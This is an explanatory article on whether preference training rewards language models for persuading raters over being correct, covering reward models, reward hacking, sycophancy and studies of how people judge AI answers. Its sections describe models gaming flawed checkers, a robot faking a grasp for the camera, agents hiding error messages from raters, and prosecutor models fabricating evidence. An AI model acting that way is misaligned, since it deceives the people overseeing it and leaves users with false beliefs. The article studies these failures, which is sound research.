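# Does Preference Training Reward Winning Disagreements with Raters over Being Correct?

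## How preference training works, and what it means to disagree with a rater

Preference training is a family of methods that adjust a language model using judgments about which of its answers is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI said it used to train ChatGPT when it released the model in 2022. A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers first train it to imitate good answers, then use preference training to make it give answers that raters, the people who judge them, consider better. Because training treats a rater's judgment as the measure of quality, a model can be rewarded for being right, for giving the answer the rater already believed, or for persuading the rater of something false. Which of these is rewarded most depends on the details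 of the training method.

Preference training predates modern chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors picked the better clip, a neural network inferred a reward function from their picks, and the researchers trained the robot or game player to maximise that reward. Researchers applied the idea to language models from 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the InstructGPT recipe as canonical: train the language model to imitate good answers, train a second model to predict raters' preferences, then train the language model to score well on the second model.

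### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user writes to a language model, "Old church windows are thicker at the bottom. How long does glass take to flow down like that?" The model produces two answers. Answer A is that glass is a very slow liquid and the panes have sagged over the centuries. Answer B is that glass does not flow measurably at room temperature, and that medieval panes were uneven when made and glaziers often set the thick edge at the bottom. B is correct, but the rater learned at school that glass flows and picks A.

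Developers collect such choices in bulk. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, used 33,000 prompts for this step and had raters rank between four and nine answers to each, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. To turn choices into numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r and ties the scores to the probability of a choice:

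P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and two points means 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings used in chess.

The scores come from a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises a loss, −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer), averaged over all the pairs. If the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss on the church-window pair is 0.31; if it scores B one point above A, the loss is 1.31. Because this rater chose A, training pushes A's score up and B's down. The loss depends only on the two scores and the rater's choice, not on whether either answer is right about glass. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often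 not the correct one, only the better of those on the screen, and sometimes every candidate is wrong.

Raters also disagree with one another. Those who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on some of the raters predicted the others' choices with 69.6% accuracy. The Bradley-Terry formula treats such differences as noise around one common scale of quality. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people slip even when the gap in quality is wide. Averaging does not remove a mistake that most raters share. If most of them learned the same wrong thing about glass, more choices only give the reward model stronger evidence that A is better.

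### From a score to a changed model

The last step trains the language model itself, which researchers now call the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Left alone, this process ends badly. The reward model is reliable only on text like the text it trained on, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual course: the score keeps rising while true quality falls, and the problem worsens as the policy drifts from the reward model's training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift:

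maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The weight β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Maximizing reward minus this penalty has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β).

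Some invented numbers show what that does. Say the starting model gives the flowing-glass answer 30% of the time and the correction 70% of the time, and the reward model scores the flowing-glass answer one point higher. With β at 1, the false answer rises to 54%. With β at 0.5 it reaches 76%, and at 0.25 it reaches 96%. A one-point preference, which corresponds to raters choosing A 73% of the time, can thus become near-certainty in the policy. The quantity 1/β is a measure of optimisation pressure. (Notation varies: Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use β for the pressure itself, so that a larger β means more drift.)

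Two common alternatives reach a similar place by other routes. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves, with the loss

−log σ(β × log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β × log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

where A is the chosen answer, π is the policy's probability for an answer, π₀ is the starting model's, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy's gain in probability over the starting model takes the place of the score, and the rater's choice of A pushes in the same direction as before. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy untouched: it draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the invented example, the false answer wins whenever it turns up among the draws, which happens 76% of the time with four draws and 99.7% of the time with sixteen.

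Developers now combine these steps with many others. Lambert describes recipes in which an automatic checker, such as a test suite for code or a known answer in mathematics, supplies the reward for a large part of the training, so raters' opinions don't affect that part. Not every request can be checked automatically. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, an influential Chinese reasoning model, mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Developers also use AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is not public.

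### Correctness, approval and the training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities in its experiment on misleading answers. Correctness is what the developer wants, and establishing it may take several experts with no time limit. Human approval is an individual rater's verdict, typically made in a hurry. The proxy reward is the number that training raises, normally a reward model's score. Approval stands in for correctness because experts are expensive, and the proxy stands in for approval because even ordinary raters are too expensive to consult at every step. In the church-window case, B is the more correct answer but this rater prefers A, and the proxy reward will also be higher for A if enough raters resemble this one. The share of wrong answers that raters approve is their false positive rate.

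The gap between the proxy and approval is easier to notice than the gap between approval and correctness. If a reward model gives a high score to rambling or repetitive text, a person who reads the text will reject it. But when a person approves of an incorrect answer, the person who would check for the error is the one who made it.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes an early example of the second kind. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the evaluators to be grasping. The robot needed no notion of a camera or a viewer to deceive them, because positions that looked like a grasp earned reward and training made them more frequent. The researchers fixed the problem without changing the learning method, by adding thick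 white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

Reward hacking is the general name for such failures, though its definition is not settled. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house where three rooms matter equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although cleaning those two rooms is worth twice as much. They also proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one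 of the two rewards is constant. Practically every reward model is therefore hackable, but the proof does not show whether a given training run will hack it.

Later definitions focus on the effects of optimisation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the term when training shifts probability towards answers that score well on the proxy while the true objective suffers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds the condition that the policy must end up worse by the true reward than some base policy, such as the model before training. Wen and colleagues require only that the proxy rises markedly and correctness does not. A model that gains approval while its accuracy stays the same is therefore hacking its reward under Wen and colleagues' definition but not under the one in *Correlated Proxies*. The looser definition is more useful for studying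 disagreements with raters, because a model that wins more arguments without being right more often leaves more people with false beliefs, even if its own error rate doesn't change.

### Three kinds of rater

Whether raters approve of correct answers depends a good deal on who the raters are. Paid annotators follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, gave them detailed written guidance and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors mostly judged answers to customers' prompts and had to infer what the customer wanted. When criteria conflicted, they prioritized helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Rating time also varies with the task. The contractors who compared robot clips in 2017 took three to five seconds per pair, while Wen and colleagues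 allowed their evaluators three minutes for an answer about a long passage and ten minutes for a computer program.

Voters on a comparison site such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) write their own prompts, read answers from two anonymous models and say which is better, or call a tie. They know what they wanted to find out but may know little about the subject, which is often why they asked. Unlike annotators, they get no training or instructions.

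Ordinary chatbot users give feedback in passing. Some products show them two answers and record which one they pick. More often, users can rate a single answer with a thumbs up or down, without seeing an alternative. They too wrote the prompt, and they spend as long reading as their own purpose requires. Depending on the product, their feedback may train the next model or only help evaluate it.

Lambert's list of open questions includes one inspired by the RLHF researcher John Schulman: whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the two roles might prevent sycophancy, which is agreeing with a person when the facts or sound judgment call for correcting them. But it would make long conversations impractical to rate, because the person who judges each reply normally writes the next message.

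### What counts as a disagreement

A model disagrees with a rater when its answer differs from the one the rater believes. The prompt may reveal the rater's belief. Shapira and colleagues use "stance" for the position a message conveys, even if the user only implies it. For example, the question about church windows implies that glass flows without stating it. They measure how strongly an answer endorses the stance, whether or not the stance is true, but count the endorsement as sycophancy only when the stance is false.

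When the prompt shows the user's view, the model can easily concede by adopting that view in its first reply, before any argument starts. An annotator judging someone else's prompt may hold an opinion that appears nowhere in the text, and then the model can only lean towards what raters in general tend to believe. But a fluent argument that glass flows can persuade a reader even when the model has no information about that reader's opinion.

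When a question has two possible answers and the model and rater disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the model either keeps its answer or switches to the rater's.

| | The model holds its answer | The model concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, rater wrong | Wanted: the rater may drop a false belief | Unwanted: the rater keeps a false belief, now with the model's support |
| Model wrong, rater right | Unwanted: the rater may drop a true belief | Wanted: the model accepts a correction |

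With more than two possible answers both sides can be wrong, and then neither outcome leaves the rater with the truth.

The table rules out some simple fixes. A training rule against changing raters' minds would penalise answer B, even though someone who believes that glass flows benefits from that answer only if it changes their mind. A rule against conceding would produce a model that defends its own errors. Developers want the model to hold its position when it is right and concede when the rater is right.

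The rater cannot directly make the reward depend on truth, because the rater rewards what seems right at the moment of judging. Answer B gets approval if it convinces someone who believed in flowing glass, and answer A gets the same approval if it convinces someone who doubted the story. An answer that concedes to a firm believer may get approval without convincing anyone. Truth can still affect whether an answer convinces the rater, if true answers are easier to argue for or if raters check what they read, and the odds of convincing the rater then determine how well persuasion is rewarded. A reward for being right differs from a reward for winning in that some part of it still depends on the truth after an answer has convinced the rater.

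## When a convincing wrong answer earns more than a correct one

Imagine a policy that answers many questions while a rater approves or rejects each answer. Let p be the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the rater approves, and f the false positive rate. The policy's expected approval is

approval = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the rater approves 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. If the policy learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, with a confident tone and plausible details, and the rater then approves 65% of them, overall approval rises to 0.725, even though accuracy is still 50%. If the rater still approved only 40% of wrong answers, the policy would need about 81% accuracy to reach the same approval. These numbers are hypothetical.

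The equation also lets us compare the two ways of gaining approval. An extra percentage point of accuracy adds t − f points of approval, here 0.40, and an extra point on f adds 1 − p, here 0.50. Which one the model learns first depends on how hard each is to learn. On a question beyond its ability, the model may be able to learn a more convincing manner but not to answer more accurately.

Persuasion also makes accuracy less valuable. When f is 0.65, another point of accuracy adds only 0.15 points of approval. Accuracy adds nothing if f equals t, and it lowers approval if f exceeds t. Persuasion, in turn, adds little when the model is already accurate. If 95% of answers are correct, raising f from 0.40 to 0.65 adds just over one point of approval. The incentive to persuade is therefore strongest on questions the model usually gets wrong.

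Some persuasive devices raise approval of both true and false answers. A device that raises both t and f by ten points raises overall approval by ten points at any level of accuracy, so training rewards it whether or not the policy can answer correctly.

### Why the false positive rate can rise during training

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed an equation of the same form for training in which an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, decides the reward. In their basic model the checker errs by chance, so every wrong answer to a prompt has the same probability f of passing. The outcome depends on the sign of t − f, known as Youden's index, where t is the probability that a correct answer passes. If the index is positive, training drives the share of wrong answers towards zero, and the checker's errors only slow this. If it is zero, accuracy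 drifts, and if it is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. The researchers found the predicted turning point when they trained a small language model to write Python programs and artificially corrupted the rewards.

By this reasoning, the policy in the example would still become accurate, but later, because t − f is still positive at 0.15. But the reasoning assumes that f is the same for every wrong answer. Suppose the rater approves 30% of plainly written wrong answers and 80% of polished ones. If one wrong answer in five is polished, f is 0.40. Training favours the polished ones, and when they make up seven in ten wrong answers, f is 0.65, even though the rater is as careful as before. If every wrong answer is polished, f equals t and accuracy earns no extra reward. Training therefore rewards persuasion because the rater approves some kinds of wrong answer more often than others. If the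 rater approved 40% of wrong answers at random, the policy would have no way to raise f.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on decimal arithmetic, using a checker that had the correct results but was deliberately made faulty. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker instead accepted wrong results close to the right one, f rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned full reward, and accuracy stalled.

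In other runs the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened their answers with it, mostly reasoned correctly and stalled at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output, and accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports these figures and concludes that, across the studies, the outcome depends more on whether a policy can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs.

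These experiments show that f measured before training is a poor predictor of f afterwards. They cannot show how far people's false positive rate would rise, because a keyword filter is much cruder than a human reader.

### Which behaviours grow

Shapira and colleagues have a more general result, which starts from the exact solution to reward maximisation with a KL penalty. With β now standing for optimisation pressure, as in their paper, that solution weights each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward. Let g be 1 for answers that show some behaviour and 0 for the rest. Then

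change in the behaviour's share = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

where the covariance and the average range over the starting model's answers to one prompt. The covariance is positive when answers that show the behaviour carry more weight, on average, than answers that don't. A behaviour therefore grows exactly when it covaries with the weight e^(βr). Truth enters only through r.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers show the behaviour and have a reward of 1, the other 70% have a reward of 0.5, and β is 2. The weights are e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, and their average is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72 = 4.12. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance is the share of answers with the behaviour, times the share without it, times the difference between their average weights, which here is 0.3 × 0.7 × 4.67 = 0.98. Dividing by 4.12 gives 0.24, so the behaviour's share rises from 30% to about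 54%. The flowing-glass answer reached the same figure earlier with a gap of one point and a β of 1, because only the product of β and the gap matters when each group has a single reward.

Under weak pressure, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the direction of change depends only on the sign of the reward gap, the difference in average reward between answers with and without the behaviour. Under strong pressure, the reward gap may not predict the direction of change, because the exponential gives so much weight to a few very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample that can be adapted to persuasion. Suppose every correct answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten wrong answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth, an unusually convincing one, has a reward of 3. Wrong answers earn 0.3 on average, so the reward gap favours correct answers. Starting from an even split,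 a β of 0.5 lowers the share of wrong answers to 45%, but a β of 2 raises it to 85%. Nearly all of that 85% are convincing wrong answers, which began as 5% of all answers.

Best-of-N sampling behaves similarly, except that it depends on an answer's reward rank, not on how far its reward exceeds the others. In the same example, drawing 16 answers and keeping the highest-reward answer would yield a convincing wrong answer 56% of the time, and drawing 64 would do so 96% of the time. A developer who checked only average rewards would expect both methods to improve accuracy.

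The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Real algorithms stop short of that optimum, and the policy may be unable to represent it. The theorem predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

In preference training, the reward gap that optimisation amplifies comes from the raters' comparisons. Shapira and colleagues trace it with the mixed-pair bias statistic. A mixed pair consists of one answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. If raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability P, the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), are the difference in score that the Bradley-Terry formula needs to produce P. The statistic is the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs drawn from the starting model. If it is positive, the reward model will give agreeing answers higher scores on average, whatever makes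 raters prefer them.

The statistic equals the reward gap if data is unlimited and choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, doesn't affect the gap between the groups.

A reward model can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because the direction it favours depends on the average log-odds of winning. Log-odds grow without limit as a preference becomes lopsided, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, a log-odds of +0.41, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time, a log-odds of −4.60. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model will favour correction.

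The same arithmetic can work against correctness. If most wrong answers narrowly lose to correct ones but one in ten wins 99% of the time, raters prefer the correct answer in 54% of comparisons, but wrong answers receive a higher reward on average. A developer could wrongly conclude from the raw win rate that training on the data rewards correctness.

Real choices may not fit the formula. Raters as a group may prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also prove that the gap must be positive if the statistic is positive and large enough relative to the reward model's error on mixed pairs. The reward will therefore reflect a strong bias in the data but may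 not reflect a slight one.

### What it takes to apply the theorem to persuasion

The covariance result holds for any behaviour that can be defined as a property of an answer. Shapira and colleagues apply it to agreement, which fits well because an answer can be compared with the view expressed in the prompt. Persuasion, however, is an effect on a reader, and the same paragraph may convince one rater but not another. To apply the result to persuasion, a researcher has to choose features of the text that stand in for persuasiveness, such as unwarranted confidence or invented evidence, and mark them in the starting model's answers.

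The researcher also has to know which answers are true. If confident answers earn more reward, this may be because correct answers are usually the confident ones, in which case the reward for confidence is partly a reward for accuracy. Comparing confident wrong answers with hesitant wrong answers to the same prompt removes this ambiguity and shows whether training will push f up. Comparing convincing wrong answers with correct ones shows whether training will push accuracy down. Both reward gaps can exist together, but a model can also learn to make its errors more convincing without making more of them.

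In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) did much of their work in a simulated courtroom, using records of more than 1,200 criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model played the prosecutor and argued for conviction in three turns, and another model played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each turn. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count anything the prosecutor cited as evidence that did not trace back to the list as fabricated.

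The researchers marked 42 persuasion strategies in 8,800 transcripts and correlated each with the juror's final belief. They first removed differences due to the case, the prompt and the prosecutor model, since a strong case is easy to win by any method. Misrepresenting the evidence, pressing the juror to change belief and inventing facts were among the strategies most strongly associated with success. Their use also grew most when the researchers trained the prosecutors on the reward. Against a juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller of two prosecutor models raised belief by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after, out of a possible 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

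Logical argument also correlated with success. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so the models could adopt whichever were easiest to learn. The growth in fabrication also didn't depend entirely on an intention to mislead. When the researchers asked the prosecutor models whether particular fabricated claims were facts about the case, versions from later in training were worse at spotting the fabrications than earlier ones.

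The covariance theorem predicts this pattern, but the setting differs from preference training. Only persuasion was rewarded here, whereas a rater's approval also depends on helpfulness, clarity and whatever the rater manages to verify. The juror was a language model, and the same model marked the strategies, so its blind spots could affect both variables in the correlation. Showing the effect in ordinary RLHF would require human approval as the reward and an independent record of the truth.

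### When raters see only part of what happened

In the cases so far, the rater could read everything the model produced. When a model acts as an agent that runs commands, browses websites or edits files, the rater may see only a summary or a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a rater who receives partial observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whichever outcome seems better under that belief. If each course of events always produces the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the rater, even if another policy performs better.

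In the main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The rater reads only the log. Installing both is worth 11, installing only the drivers and stopping is worth 1, and a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace. The rater would dislike this, and a hidden failure is worth −5.

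If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth −5). A rater who finds the two equally likely values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 for an openly reported failure. Successful installations look the same either way, so suppressing errors makes the agent look better overall. If CUDA installs correctly half the time, open reporting is worth 3.5 on average and appears to the rater to be worth 3.5, while suppression is worth 3.0 but appears to be worth 4.5. RLHF therefore selects suppression unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

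Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better than the truly best policy, and the rater overestimates it more. Their second failure, overjustification, occurs when a policy gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less. In their example, an agent successfully installs a package, which normally produces no message. If the rater suspects that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print a long report that the rater would rather not have. They prove that if the best-looking policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not the best-looking, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of these failures.

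Both errors have a counterpart in the approval equation. Subtracting accuracy from approval leaves

approval − p = (1 − p) × f − p × (1 − t)

The first term is the share of all answers that the rater wrongly approves, and the second is the share that the rater wrongly rejects. In the opening example they are 0.20 and 0.10, and the new rhetoric raises the first to 0.325. A model can also gain by shrinking the second term, such as by defending a correct answer at length to a sceptical rater. That defence is welcome if the rater learns something from it, but it is overjustification if it mostly wastes the rater's time.

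Partial observation differs from haste or lack of skill because even a rater with unlimited time and perfect judgement could not tell the two silent logs apart. But it affects training in much the same way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the framework to a rater who sees everything but cannot evaluate it, such as someone reading an attempted proof that is too hard to follow. In both cases, the important factor is the difference between what happened and what the rater believes happened.

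One natural fix is to work out what the rater believed and correct the reward accordingly. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best policy in three of four cases where the standard method failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth case, the agent kept hiding errors because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices contain no information about the difference in value between suppressing them and not.

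### When the incentive disappears

If raters catch every wrong answer, the false positive rate f is zero, and a model can gain approval only by being right more often or by having more of its correct answers recognised. A low average f is weaker protection. Egashira and colleagues changed their arithmetic checker to tolerate errors in only one direction, which halved the range of near-misses it accepted. This lowered f at the start of training, but final accuracy was worse because the checker now pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

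Automatic checks also vary in how often they accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison on a set of mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and a language model judge accepted 33.6% of them. For software repairs, the survey cites an automated attacker that found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. An answer is therefore checkable only if the check can test what matters on the answers the trained policy will produce.

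Occasional reliable checks can protect accuracy without removing the persuasive behaviour. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at one training step in ten, accuracy largely recovered in the runs where it had stalled. Where accuracy had collapsed, they needed to use it at every second step. In most of these runs, the models kept the feature that fooled the faulty checker and combined it with correct reasoning, so f still rose to 1.

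The gap between appearance and value would also close if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. A rater who knew that an agent always attempts the installation and always hides its failures would read a silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues regard such a rater as unrealistic. Training makes that knowledge harder to get because it keeps changing the policy.

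Finally, training of this kind cannot produce a behaviour that has zero probability in the starting model, as both the reweighting formula and the analysis by Rad and colleagues imply. Shapira and colleagues add that the shift is negligible when the starting model almost never gives the alternative answer, but this holds only at moderate pressure. In the worked example, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, a behaviour that starts at 1% rises to 2.7% when β is 2, but to 60% when β is 10.

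In the arithmetic experiments, rare features that tended to accompany correct answers spread. Those that tended to accompany wrong answers mostly faded because correct answers were earning reward at the same time. But rare wrong answers could still take over in a mathematics run described by Gupta and Joshi, where a language model judged the answers and sometimes approved empty ones. In five of ten repetitions, the policy found a loophole of this kind and accuracy collapsed, usually because the policy settled on empty answers within about 170 steps.

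## What raters approve when they cannot easily check the answer

Experimenters can measure people's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approve, by showing them answers that only the experimenters know to be right or wrong. Experimenters can also measure how much this rate rises when wrong answers are more confident, better explained or more forcefully argued.

### Confident wording hides errors

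Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the tone with an instruction that raters could not see. One version told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, and another told them to sound authoritative and persuasive. Paid crowdworkers recruited through Prolific marked each answer for factual errors and six other faults. The researchers also marked a sample themselves, as a stand-in for experts. The percentages are the shares of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

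| Instructed tone | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, and crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Even if every reported error was real, the workers missed at least 43% of the faulty answers in the cautious version, 79% in the version with no style instruction and 91% in the assertive version. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and found at most about fifteen faulty ones in any style. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

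The crowdworkers were asked to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of fault.

Preference training usually relies on an overall verdict, not a list of errors. Hosking and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers sound more assertive. General impressions also affected judgments of fact. Crowdworkers marked answers as factually wrong more often when the answers belonged to a different prompt, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

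The researchers also found that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same level of rated quality. They took this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. It is preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways.

### Explanations help people accept right answers more than reject wrong ones

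Current chatbots often show their reasoning or explain their answers, which could help a rater find mistakes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had studied science and mathematics at school but could not solve most of the problems themselves. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned $0.25 for every correct verdict, on top of a $3 fee.

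| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

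The three columns of figures are t, f and t − f from the approval equation. The figures support a weaker claim than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Seeing the full reasoning raised approval of right answers by about 15 points and left approval of wrong ones unchanged, so participants learned something from it. The one-sided argument raised approval of wrong answers by 4 points, but each group gave only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, and two groups of that size can easily differ by 7 points by chance. The firmer finding is that participants approved about half of the wrong answers in every condition, even though they lost money by doing so.

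Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, the two-sided one 72% and the full reasoning 57%. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they approved 87% of the answers and 56% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 36% approved and 67% correct when they did not. If these helpfulness ratings were the reward, training would favour the one-sided argument, which had the highest false positive rate in the study.

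Explanations are more useful when the reader can follow the argument unaided. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which contain everything needed to check an answer. The AI was right 60% of the time. When people saw only its answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With an explanation written by a language model, those shares rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, though people still failed to correct more than half of the errors.

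Seeing the working may not help people who can already solve the problems. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test answers to competition-style mathematics problems. The students judged the answers correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

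Zhu and colleagues also studied how preference training changes explanations, using language models as raters because judging so many answers by hand would have taken too long. They followed an open model called Tulu through its training and examined wrong answers to school mathematics problems that the raters had missed when they saw only the answer. When the raters also saw the working, they caught 72% of these errors after the model had learned to imitate good answers, and 60% after direct preference optimisation. The researchers suggest that preference training had made the working behind wrong answers more fluent and removed clues to the error. But the model had also become more accurate, so its remaining mistakes may have been on harder problems, where errors are harder to see.

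### When a model argues for the wrong answer

In the experiments on explanations, the models were mostly trying to answer the question. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tests how far a model can move people when it is trying to win. The researchers gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some questions were trivia, some contained misleading cues, and some asked for forecasts. A fifth of the participants worked alone. The others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade them. For each question, a random draw determined whether the partner was told to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Participants knew that the partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

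| Quiz takers' accuracy | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15 when it argued against the truth. Both effects were larger than those of the human persuaders. The loss was larger than the gain partly because people who start at 70% have more room to fall than to rise. In proportion, truthful arguments removed about 41% of the mistakes people would have made alone, while misleading ones spoiled about 22% of their correct answers.

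If choosing an answer counts as approving it, these figures also fit the approval equation. People working alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, a 40-point difference. When Claude argued for an answer, they chose it 82% of the time if it was right and 45% if it was wrong, a 37-point difference. Claude's arguments raised both t and f but left the advantage of being right almost unchanged. The equation implies that training would reward such arguments at any level of accuracy. In a follow-up with DeepSeek V3 and a partly different set of questions, people scored 75.3% alone, 83.6% with truthful arguments and 57.8% with misleading ones. The advantage of being right shrank more there, from 51 points to 41.

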